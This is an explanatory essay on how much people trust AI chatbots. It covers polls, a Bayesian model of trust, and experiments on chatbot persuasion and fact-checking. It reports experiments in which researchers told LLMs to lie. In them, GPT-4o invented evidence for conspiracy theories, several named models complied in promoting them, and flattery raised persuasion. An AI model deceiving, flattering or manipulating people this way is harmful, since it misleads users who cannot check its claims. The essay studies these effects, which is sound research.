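One way to tell them apart is to see how people react when a source they distrust confirms what they already believe. After two unwelcome claims, Ben's trust in the chatbot is 0.23. If it then makes a claim that he already gives a credence of 0.9, his trust should rise only to 0.33 and his credence only to 0.93. If he instead shares a screenshot of the answer as proof that he was right, he isn't following Bayes' rule. Experiments on partisans and AI, discussed later, offer more direct evidence about motive.

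### Rebuilding trust from claims both sides can check

People who lost trust in a chatbot by judging it against their own opinions can regain that trust once they judge it against facts. Suppose Anna and Ben ask the chatbot ten more questions whose answers they can both check, and it gets nine right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot is reliable by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Ben's trust rises from 0.23 to 0.92 and Anna's from 0.86 to more than 0.99. Their opinions about political violence no longer affect the result, because they aren't using those opinions to judge the answers. Checkable claims can also be used to score an AI.

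The questions have to resemble the disputed one. A chatbot slanted only on politics would answer questions about eclipses as well as an honest one, so ten correct answers about eclipses shouldn't reassure Ben about its answers on political violence. Better questions are politically sensitive but have answers both people can check for themselves, such as whether a bill contains a certain clause or what a senator said in a recorded speech.

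They could also test the count that Grok cited. Ben could pick ten of the 267 right-wing incidents at random and check their accuracy against court records. An accurate list can still leave attacks out, so he should also write down ten left-wing attacks he remembers and see whether the same researchers counted them. If most are missing, Anna has a reason to trust the count less, but if they are all there, Ben loses one of his better reasons for rejecting it.

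## How much do people say they trust AI for information?

Anna and Ben both started 70% sure that the chatbot was reliable. Pollsters ask people to describe their trust in words rather than as a probability, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Based on three national polls of American adults published in 2026, one could report that 9%, 21% or 50% trust information from AI.

### Why three American polls disagree

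In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. AP-NORC is a research center that the Associated Press runs with the polling organization NORC. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March how much of the time people think they can trust "the information generated by AI", and 21% answered most or almost all of the time. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?", and 50% said "a lot" or "some".

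| Poll | Most trusting answers | Middle answer | Least trusting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 9% extremely or very confident | about 42% (everyone else) | 49% not very or not at all confident |
| Quinnipiac University | 21% most or almost all of the time | 49% only some of the time | 27% hardly ever |
| NORC | 5% a lot | 45% some | 50% not much or none |

Most of the gap comes from how the polls treat the middle answer. NORC counts "some trust" as trust, whereas the 9% excludes people who were only somewhat confident. The share of sceptical respondents is nearly the same in these two polls, at 50% and 49%. Very few people in any of the three polls trust AI strongly, and a large group gives a middle answer.

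Saying that you trust AI "some" can be sensible, because an AI may be good at one subject and bad at another. In an earlier poll by the health research organization KFF, about half of adults trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking, but most were not confident that health information from chatbots was accurate. Someone with both opinions can only say "some" when a pollster asks about AI in general.

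People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In February, a Pew Research Center survey asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Other polls ask about the industry. A CNN poll found that 69% of Americans trust the companies developing AI only a little or not at all, according to Good Morning America. That figure is often relevant to regulation, but people who distrust OpenAI can still believe ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, such as the boiling point of water.

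### Users and everyone else

Most people who answer these polls have little experience using chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries surveyed. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. Overall, 20% said they trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% said they trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

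If "users" means the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, the figures are consistent. Users who trust chatbot news make up 4.4% of everyone, and non-users who trust it make up another 15.3%, for a total of about 20%. So more than three quarters of the people who say they trust news from chatbots don't get news from them weekly. Their trust, like the distrust of other non-users, must be based largely on AI's reputation or on using AI for other things.

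The 44% and 37% figures don't show that chatbot users trust chatbots more than the press, because the 37% describes everyone and chatbot users aren't typical. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news get it from chatbots, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. People who are that interested in news may also trust the press more than average.

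### Named products and different countries

For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries in June and July 2025. They asked "how much do you trust or distrust" each of 13 named AI tools. On average, 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, 12% Microsoft's Copilot, 12% Meta AI and 4% Grok.

This ranking of trust largely reflects how many people have heard of each product. Only 15% of people had heard of Grok, so at most 15% could trust it. Among those who had heard of each product, trust was nearly the same for ChatGPT (about 40%), Copilot (38%) and Gemini (36%), but still lower for Meta AI and Grok (roughly a quarter each). Although nearly half of people had heard of Meta AI, slightly more of them distrusted it than trusted it.

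Simon and colleagues also asked how much people trusted the news in their own country:

| Country | Trust the news | Trust ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 72% | 32% |
| Japan | 60% | 31% |
| UK | 45% | 20% |
| US | 36% | 27% |
| France | 36% | 27% |
| Argentina | 31% | 37% |

Argentina was the only country where more people trusted ChatGPT than the news, and the UK was the only one where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. Six countries are too few to show whether people trust chatbots more where they trust the news less. Argentina fits that pattern, but Denmark has by far the highest trust in news and the second-highest trust in ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's larger survey suggests that people use chatbots differently where the press is weak. Asking a chatbot to evaluate a news source was among the more popular uses in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and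 in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free.

Trust was higher for the AI-written answers that now appear above search results. Among people who had seen one in the past week, 50% trusted these answers and 20% distrusted them. That 50% can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 29%, which includes people who had never heard of ChatGPT. But that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since people may trust the AI answers partly because they already trust the search engine. Many may not notice that AI wrote the answers. When asked whether they had seen one in the past week, 19% of people didn't know.

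### Doctors, websites and the press

The best comparison of AI with other sources concerns health. In *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 US adults for Pew in October 2025 and asked how accurate the information was from each source they used. Among people who got information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate. The figure was 48% for health websites such as WebMD, 18% for AI chatbots and 7% for social media. Another 58% of chatbot users called the information somewhat accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate.

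Chatbots' accuracy ratings look less poor next to those of the press and the government. Among people who got health information from news organizations, 19% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans called it highly accurate. For government health agencies, the figures were 29% and 20%. But each source's users rated it, so the comparison is partly between different groups of people.

Other health polls sound much more favourable to AI. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found in June 2026 that 47% of people who use chatbots for health find the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it unhelpful. The question, as given in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), was "how helpful" the information is, and people can find an answer helpful because it was quick, free or easy to follow.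 The 47% therefore doesn't show that opinion of chatbots' accuracy has more than doubled since the October survey, in which 18% of users called chatbot health information highly accurate and 48% called it highly convenient. TUN's *Survey Reveals Growing Trust in AI-Generated Health Information Among Americans* reports that in April 2025 most respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey considered such information reliable. That may also be consistent with Pew's results, if people who call it "somewhat accurate" would call it reliable.

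Even estimates of how many people use AI depend on how the question is asked. In October 2025, about 41% of Americans said they got health information from chatbots at least rarely. In June 2026, only 34% said they used chatbots for any of eight health reasons. Use almost certainly didn't fall, because KFF (2026) found that monthly use of AI for health information had risen from 17% to 29% in two years. The June figure may be lower because Pew asked the health questions only of people who had already said they use chatbots, and someone who only reads AI answers in search results might have said they don't.

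A chatbot built on official sources won't necessarily inspire more confidence. The America.gov chatbot relies on federal information for questions like who won the 2020 election, and few Americans trust that information much. AP-NORC found that the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about elections and politics fell from 22% in 2024 to 13% in 2026.

### Age, education and party

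Young people use AI the most, but they don't clearly trust it the most. In NORC's poll, 55% of adults under 30 had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, as did 55% of those aged 45 to 59 and 50% of those over 60. Adults aged 30 to 44 trusted it least, at 42%. NORC suggests that this generation is warier because it has seen technology bubbles burst, but the poll didn't test that explanation. With 1,090 people split into four age groups, the gap between 42% and 50% could also be due to chance.

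Trust rose with education, from 41% among people with a high school education or less to 61% among graduates. It was also higher among men (54%) than women (46%). The same groups use AI more, so education and sex may not affect trust independently of use. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, perhaps because they have fewer alternatives.

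There is less sign of a party divide over chatbots than over the press. The Reuters Institute found that people on the far left and far right use chatbots for news at almost the same rate (16% and 15%), above the average of 10%. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* surveyed Americans in August 2025 and, among those who get news from chatbots, found no major party difference in how often they see news there that they think is inaccurate. This is limited evidence of agreement, because Democrats and Republicans could report seeing inaccurate news equally often but disagree about which news is inaccurate.

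Trust in AI companies may be becoming partisan. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties hardly differed. These figures don't show whether politics affects which chatbot people choose or whether they believe a given answer.

### Can users tell what is true?

Many people who get news from chatbots say they have trouble telling what is true. In Pew's August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. Of all these users, 33% found it difficult to determine what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure. Being unsure whether one can tell true news from false is hardly better than finding it difficult. AP-NORC found that 20% of Americans overall think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information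 is accurate.

About half of the people who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. The share was 59% among adults under 30 and 36% among those 65 and older. Younger people may be better at spotting errors, or they may read more chatbot answers and so see more bad ones. They may also be wrong about which answers are inaccurate. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from survey responses alone, without checking the chatbots' answers.

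Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in the US and India who use chatbots at least weekly, and watched them use chatbots. Their study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), *Action, Ease & Personalization*, found that participants generally trusted chatbots and generally distrusted the news media, apart from the outlets they used themselves. Participants tended to take links as a sign that an answer was accurate, but rarely clicked on them. They checked an answer mainly when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already assumed.

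That last habit could make disagreements worse. If Anna and Ben each check only the answers that surprise them, each will catch the chatbot's errors that go against their own side and miss those that favour it. Several interviewees checked answers by asking a second chatbot, which is a weak test because chatbots make many of the same mistakes. CNTI's sample was too small and too unusual to show how common any of this is.

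### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

People who use AI more also trust it more in every survey here that compares the two. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who had never used it. Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of people who often get health information from chatbots call that information highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. NORC interprets its result as a sign that trust and use reinforce each other. That may well be true, but NORC measured trust only once, and it would have found the same pattern if only people who already trusted AI had started using it.

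Distrust appears to keep some people from using chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*, 45% of Americans who don't use chatbots said in 2026 that not trusting the information to be accurate was a major reason, and 30% called it a minor one. But 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, so better accuracy alone might not get them to use chatbots.

The evidence that using AI makes people trust it is weaker. If it did, we would expect trust to rise as more people use AI, but the trends are mixed. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% between 2024 and 2026 and that confidence in AI information improved. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% between April 2025 and March 2026, but trust hardly changed. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October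 2025 and then slipped while use kept rising.

These trends do little to show whether using AI leads people to trust it or trusting it leads them to use it. Even if starting to use AI occasionally raised a person's chance of trusting it from 20% to 56%, the full gap in NORC's poll, the 6% of Americans who started using it between Quinnipiac's two polls would have raised overall trust by only about two points. An ordinary poll can't reliably detect a change that small. Average trust among users and among non-users can also change without anyone changing their mind. If the most trusting non-users start using chatbots but trust them less than existing users do, the average falls in both groups. To find out which way the influence runs, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or give some of them access at random.

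Many people use AI without trusting it. A fifth of the daily AI users NORC surveyed had little or no trust in its information. The people CNTI interviewed had come across wrong and outdated answers, but none had stopped using chatbots because of them.

### What a stated attitude leaves out

None of these polls measures epistemic trust directly, because they don't record what people do with an answer. A daily user who reports "not much" trust might still act on every answer. Simon and colleagues found that 46% of people who trust AI search answers say they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. Trusting users may therefore do more checking, or they may be clicking to read more. They may also have come to trust the answers because the sources supported them. All of this relies on what people remember or are willing to admit about their habits.

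A poll can't show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because that depends on how often the answers they get are right. Poll responses are also vague, since "somewhat accurate" could mean right 60% of the time to one person and 95% to another. "Some trust" may be too little for someone whose questions a chatbot answers correctly 90% of the time, but too much for someone who mostly asks about obscure local news, where the chatbot may be wrong more often.

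One of AP-NORC's questions comes closer to an actual dispute over facts. It asked how likely people would be to consider information factual if it had each of several characteristics. People were most likely to accept information based in data. If the information was "verified by an AI bot or agent", 9% said they would be very likely to consider it factual, 24% somewhat likely and 66% not likely. Even being told that most people think something is true did better than AI verification. Yet a third of the people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is. Anna might therefore use a chatbot to settle the question of political violence for herself, and then find that its answer does little to convince Ben.

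## Does people's trust follow an AI's accuracy?

Trust is well calibrated if it is high for sources that are usually right and low for sources that are usually wrong. Experimenters can test this by setting an AI's accuracy and seeing whether people follow its advice, which pollsters can't do.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Each question had two answers to choose from, and students who tried them beforehand got only 47% right. Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an LLM that the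 researchers told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

In the first four conversations, the LLM was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the LLM always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched answers.

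| Experiment | Participant's view on the last question | Feedback | Switched if the LLM had been right four times | Switched if it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback, because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or none. Students who received it followed the previously helpful LLM far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the LLM that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

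In the third experiment, though, the LLM's last answer was always wrong, so the trust that the 67% had learned from its earlier accuracy led them to give up a correct answer. A good record helps only if the adviser stays as accurate.

People who were unsure of their answer also reacted too little to feedback. In the model used earlier for Anna and Ben, four known errors should reduce trust from 0.7 to less than 0.01. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the answer of an LLM that had been wrong four times, compared with about 40% expected by chance. That group rated the LLM's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so people can say in a survey that they don't trust an AI and still follow its answers.

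### Why feedback mattered so much

People often judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already know, but participants in the experiments could not tell the LLMs apart this way. Of the first four questions, each participant had answered two confidently and correctly, and two confidently and wrongly. The always-right LLM agreed with the two correct answers and the always-wrong LLM agreed with the two wrong ones, so each LLM agreed with the participant exactly twice. Outside the laboratory, people whose confident opinions are mostly true can learn something about an AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with those opinions.

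Even so, participants noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among participants who got no feedback, the LLM persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48% when it argued for a false one. Participants did not become more sceptical on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

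People also trusted the LLM before they had seen whether it was accurate. In a fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with it on the first question switched to its answer. A run of correct answers raised that figure only slightly, if at all, while errors lowered it. Participants couldn't tell whether an LLM that repeatedly gave wrong answers was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

These results have limits. The first three experiments used students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers chose questions that people find hard. Five short conversations in one sitting can't show how trust changes over months of use. An LLM told to argue for a wrong answer may also sound different from one that is wrong by mistake. Few people care whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball, so people may change their answer to that question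 more easily than they would change a political belief.

### Do people trust AI more than other people?

In some older studies of computer advice, people judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In others, people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which is called algorithm appreciation.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment showed signs of both. It used American adults from an online panel, who all got feedback and were advised by either an LLM or another participant. People followed the LLM more readily, ending up with its answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the human adviser. But mistakes reduced the LLM's influence more. On the last question, an LLM that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers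 were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the others, so the results don't show that people simply prefer machines. The LLM's messages were four times as long as the humans', and its arguments were often better. When arguing for a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. One human wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", and an adviser who gives the right answer for a bad reason may not deserve much more trust next time.

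### When the truth had an advantage

Across the four experiments, the LLM was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but mainly with people who were confident in their answer. When people were 50% confident, it was about as persuasive arguing for a false answer as for a true one. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them of a true answer than of a false one. Confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right, but made less difference when they were wrong.

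This protects people less than it seems to, because they usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. True answers were also no more persuasive than false ones when the LLM just stated an answer, without a conversation or any argument.

Human advisers in the fourth experiment persuaded people on the last question 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The LLM persuaded people 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, a gap that could be due to chance. The LLM's gap may be smaller because a skilled persuader can make almost any case sound good. The gap may also not come from truth, because the LLM would usually have given the true answer by default, and it may argue better for its default answers.

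### Persuading people of truths and falsehoods

Conversations with an AI can also correct false beliefs that people care about. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and they investigated why in *Just the Facts* (2026). In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief from 0 to 100 and discussed it with an LLM. In the first experiment, the standard conversation reduced average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the LLM to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single written message that answered the person's reasons worked nearly as well as a conversation.

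That suggests people change their minds because they hear good evidence. Unfortunately, false evidence can persuade them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued for or against it. When GPT-4o had its usual safeguards but was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

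In the first of these experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants' trust in AI rose slightly more when the LLM had argued for the conspiracy theory than when it had argued against it. People who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade, whether the LLM argued for the theory or against it.

The damage was reversible, at least straight away. After the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. The one who had been 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. Debunking also produced more very large changes of mind than arguing for a theory did. It made people much more willing to post against a theory, whereas those who had come to believe one were only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in its favour.

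How well an LLM could mislead people also depended on its developer and its instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for the theories and still lowered it by 11 when arguing against them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. But restricting an AI to accurate claims doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

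Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give a possible reason why falsehoods are so persuasive. In conversations about British policy, LLMs moved people's opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The LLMs' replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. LLMs limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

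Persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and they concern opinions about policy more than beliefs about facts. But together with the conspiracy experiments, they suggest that people respond to evidence but can't check it while they are talking. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

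### Cues that raise trust without accuracy

If people can't tell whether an answer is true, they may go by how it sounds. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a fluent, confident answer can produce "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment", but they don't test this with an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their LLMs used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders did, and that such wording didn't explain why the LLMs were more persuasive. They didn't compare confident and hesitant versions of the same answer, though, so their study doesn't show that confident wording is harmless.

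Flattery has somewhat better support. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, the odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the LLM flattered them in its first message. The association held after the researchers accounted for how the person had opened the conversation, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so flattery may not be the cause. Participants who said they enjoy thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, but those who said they knew the subject well were not.

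The evidence that citations raise trust is weaker. The chatbot users CNTI interviewed took links as a sign of accuracy and rarely opened them, which suggests that a bad link could reassure people as much as a good one. But in Jones and colleagues' data, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, though the association was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the LLM's other tactics. This result may also not apply to citations, because naming an authority in an argument is different from linking to a page.

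People may also assume that a machine is more objective than a person, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether this explained their results by warning some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than without the warning. The conversations also reduced belief among people with little trust in AI, though by somewhat less. So people can be persuaded by an AI without thinking it is neutral. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half the full effect, so appearing neutral may still help a little.

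### What has changed since the first AI fact-checks

An early experiment suggested that AI fact-checks would not help people much. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, some with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports its accuracy as 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

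ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. This was in large part because ChatGPT's fact-checks were bad. They still changed what people believed. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.

Newer systems are much more accurate. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. Correct verdicts moved people's trust in a headline about one point in the right direction on a five-point scale, but wrong verdicts also changed their trust. AI fact-checks have become more useful mainly because the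 AI is right more often, and there is little sign that people have become better at noticing when it is wrong.

Some of that accuracy came from human fact-checkers, because He and colleagues took all the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and told the chatbots to consult such sites where possible. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) cautions that models may do worse on new claims. Those are also the claims for which users are least likely to find a human verdict to compare with the AI's.

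### When people dispute the feedback too

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments got feedback from the researchers and had little reason to doubt it. Feedback on a chatbot's everyday answers is often late or ambiguous, if it comes at all. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job can't be sure the advice was bad. On political questions, people may also disagree about whose feedback to believe.

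Suppose a chatbot correctly answers four questions about political violence. Anna's newspaper confirms all four answers, but a commentator Ben trusts says all four are wrong. If both start with a trust of 0.7 in the chatbot and fully believe their sources, Anna's trust rises to 0.96 and Ben's falls below 0.01, just as it would if the chatbot had been wrong each time. Both use feedback as the students did, but they have learned how often the chatbot agrees with their source, which is the same as its accuracy only if that source is right.

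More feedback may not help Ben. If a fact-checker he distrusts says that the chatbot was right, he may trust the fact-checker even less instead of trusting the chatbot more. He and Anna need feedback that both accept. They may never get it for a nationwide count of attacks, so each may go on trusting the chatbot about as much as before, however accurate it is.

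## Does politics change whether people believe an AI?

Ben might distrust a chatbot because of its politics, just as he might distrust a fact-checker. Politicians and activists are encouraging this distrust. President Trump has often called AI "woke" and has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Political donations from AI companies and their executives have prompted a left-wing campaign called QuitGPT. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such attacks make ChatGPT less convincing.

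### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased against them

In December 2025 and early January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison gave American adults pairs of statements about economics and asked which one in each pair they agreed with. One statement in each pair was a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Then 2,144 people who held at least one of six such misconceptions discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

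Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, but not in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted against their own party. Republicans read that this material came from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and Democrats read that it came from cable news, X and conservative websites. The fourth group read the same warning plus a few lines about a real donation by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had donated to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had donated a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund.

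Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the longer one. The share of people who gave up the misconception completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the longer partisan warning. The warning about bias in general made almost no difference. No group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people mind a bias only when it is against them.

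The researchers gave ChatGPT the same instructions in every group, but members of the two parties read opposite accounts of its leanings. The warnings therefore worked whether or not they described ChatGPT's real leanings. In this study they left people further from what most economists think, but the same few sentences could protect someone about to talk to a chatbot that spreads falsehoods. More than two thirds of ChatGPT's effect remained even after the longer warning.

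Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that strong partisans reacted more than weak ones. The longer warning lowered general trust in chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The drop in people's willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again was twice as large. That second drop may matter more in the long run, because a chatbot can't correct people who have stopped asking it questions.

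### Is it motive or careful reasoning?

People who expected ChatGPT to be biased argued with it rather than ignoring it. After the longer warning, participants wrote more. Another LLM compared the conversations in pairs and judged these participants more argumentative but not clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning. It would also fit ordinary caution, like that of a customer who asks harder questions after learning that a salesman works on commission.

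A better test is whether people considered the direction of the supposed bias. Suppose a Republican supports rent control, and ChatGPT, which she has just read leans left, argues against it. A left-leaning source would normally defend rent control, so on the Bayesian model of trust its opposition should be unusually convincing. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion even when people's misconceptions went against their party's usual position, as hers does. Many participants may have taken "biased against my party" as a reason to resist whatever the chatbot argued, which looks more like motivated reasoning than Bayesian updating. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the warning to Republicans counted academic sources as part of the slant, so she could reasonably suspect that the economists' view of rent control was slanted too.

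### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

He and colleagues found much less sign that politics matters. They used the two fact-checking chatbots mentioned earlier. One searched left-leaning outlets and took a liberal point of view, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and took a conservative one. The researchers never told participants that either chatbot was partisan, but they listed example outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and marked the citations with blue or red badges. Most participants worked out which way each chatbot leaned.

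In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four of them with each chatbot and rated them again. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points on average and lowered it in false ones by 0.78. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. When it called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45.

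The chatbot's politics mattered little. When a chatbot correctly rated a headline as true, participants' trust in the headline rose slightly less if the chatbot seemed to be on the other political side. This gap appeared mainly when the headline was also unwelcome, as when a conservative used a liberal-seeming chatbot to check good news for Democrats. For false headlines, the chatbot's politics made no detectable difference.

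### Do the two experiments disagree?

Much of the contrast between the 28% cut and the gap that He and colleagues call negligible comes from the units. If we randomly pick one change in trust in a true headline after a verdict from a participant's own side's chatbot, and one after a verdict from the other side's, the first will be larger about 11 percentage points more often than it will be smaller. DiGiuseppe and Robison's longer warning changed people's final agreement by 0.22 standard deviations, which is 12 or 13 points on the same measure if the ratings follow a bell curve. With true headlines, then, chatbots lost about as much influence from being on the other side as ChatGPT lost from the warning.

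This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different baselines. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a chatbot described to people as being against them with one they had read nothing about. He et al. compared an opposing chatbot with a friendly one and had no neutral version. If people discount every partisan source, including those on their own side, He et al.'s comparison would not show this.

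The results still differ for false headlines, possibly because of the warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had just read that ChatGPT might mislead them on political topics. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to infer that a chatbot leaned left or right, and nobody suggested to them that this leaning would make its verdicts wrong. They could also see that the chatbot cited articles and sometimes a fact-checking site.

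Another possible reason is that the chatbots were used for different tasks. ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk people out of an opinion they had just stated. The fact-checking chatbots judged a headline when a participant asked. Many of those participants probably had no firm opinion about the headline, so they had less to defend.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could use a single set of disputed claims and a chatbot that visibly leans one way, and warn half the participants about its politics. The chatbot would either argue or just give a verdict, citing the same sources each time. Another group should read that the chatbot favours their own party. If the warning is what matters, it should weaken verdicts about as much as arguments. If people mainly resist being argued with, participants should push back when an opposing chatbot argues, even if nobody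 has warned them.

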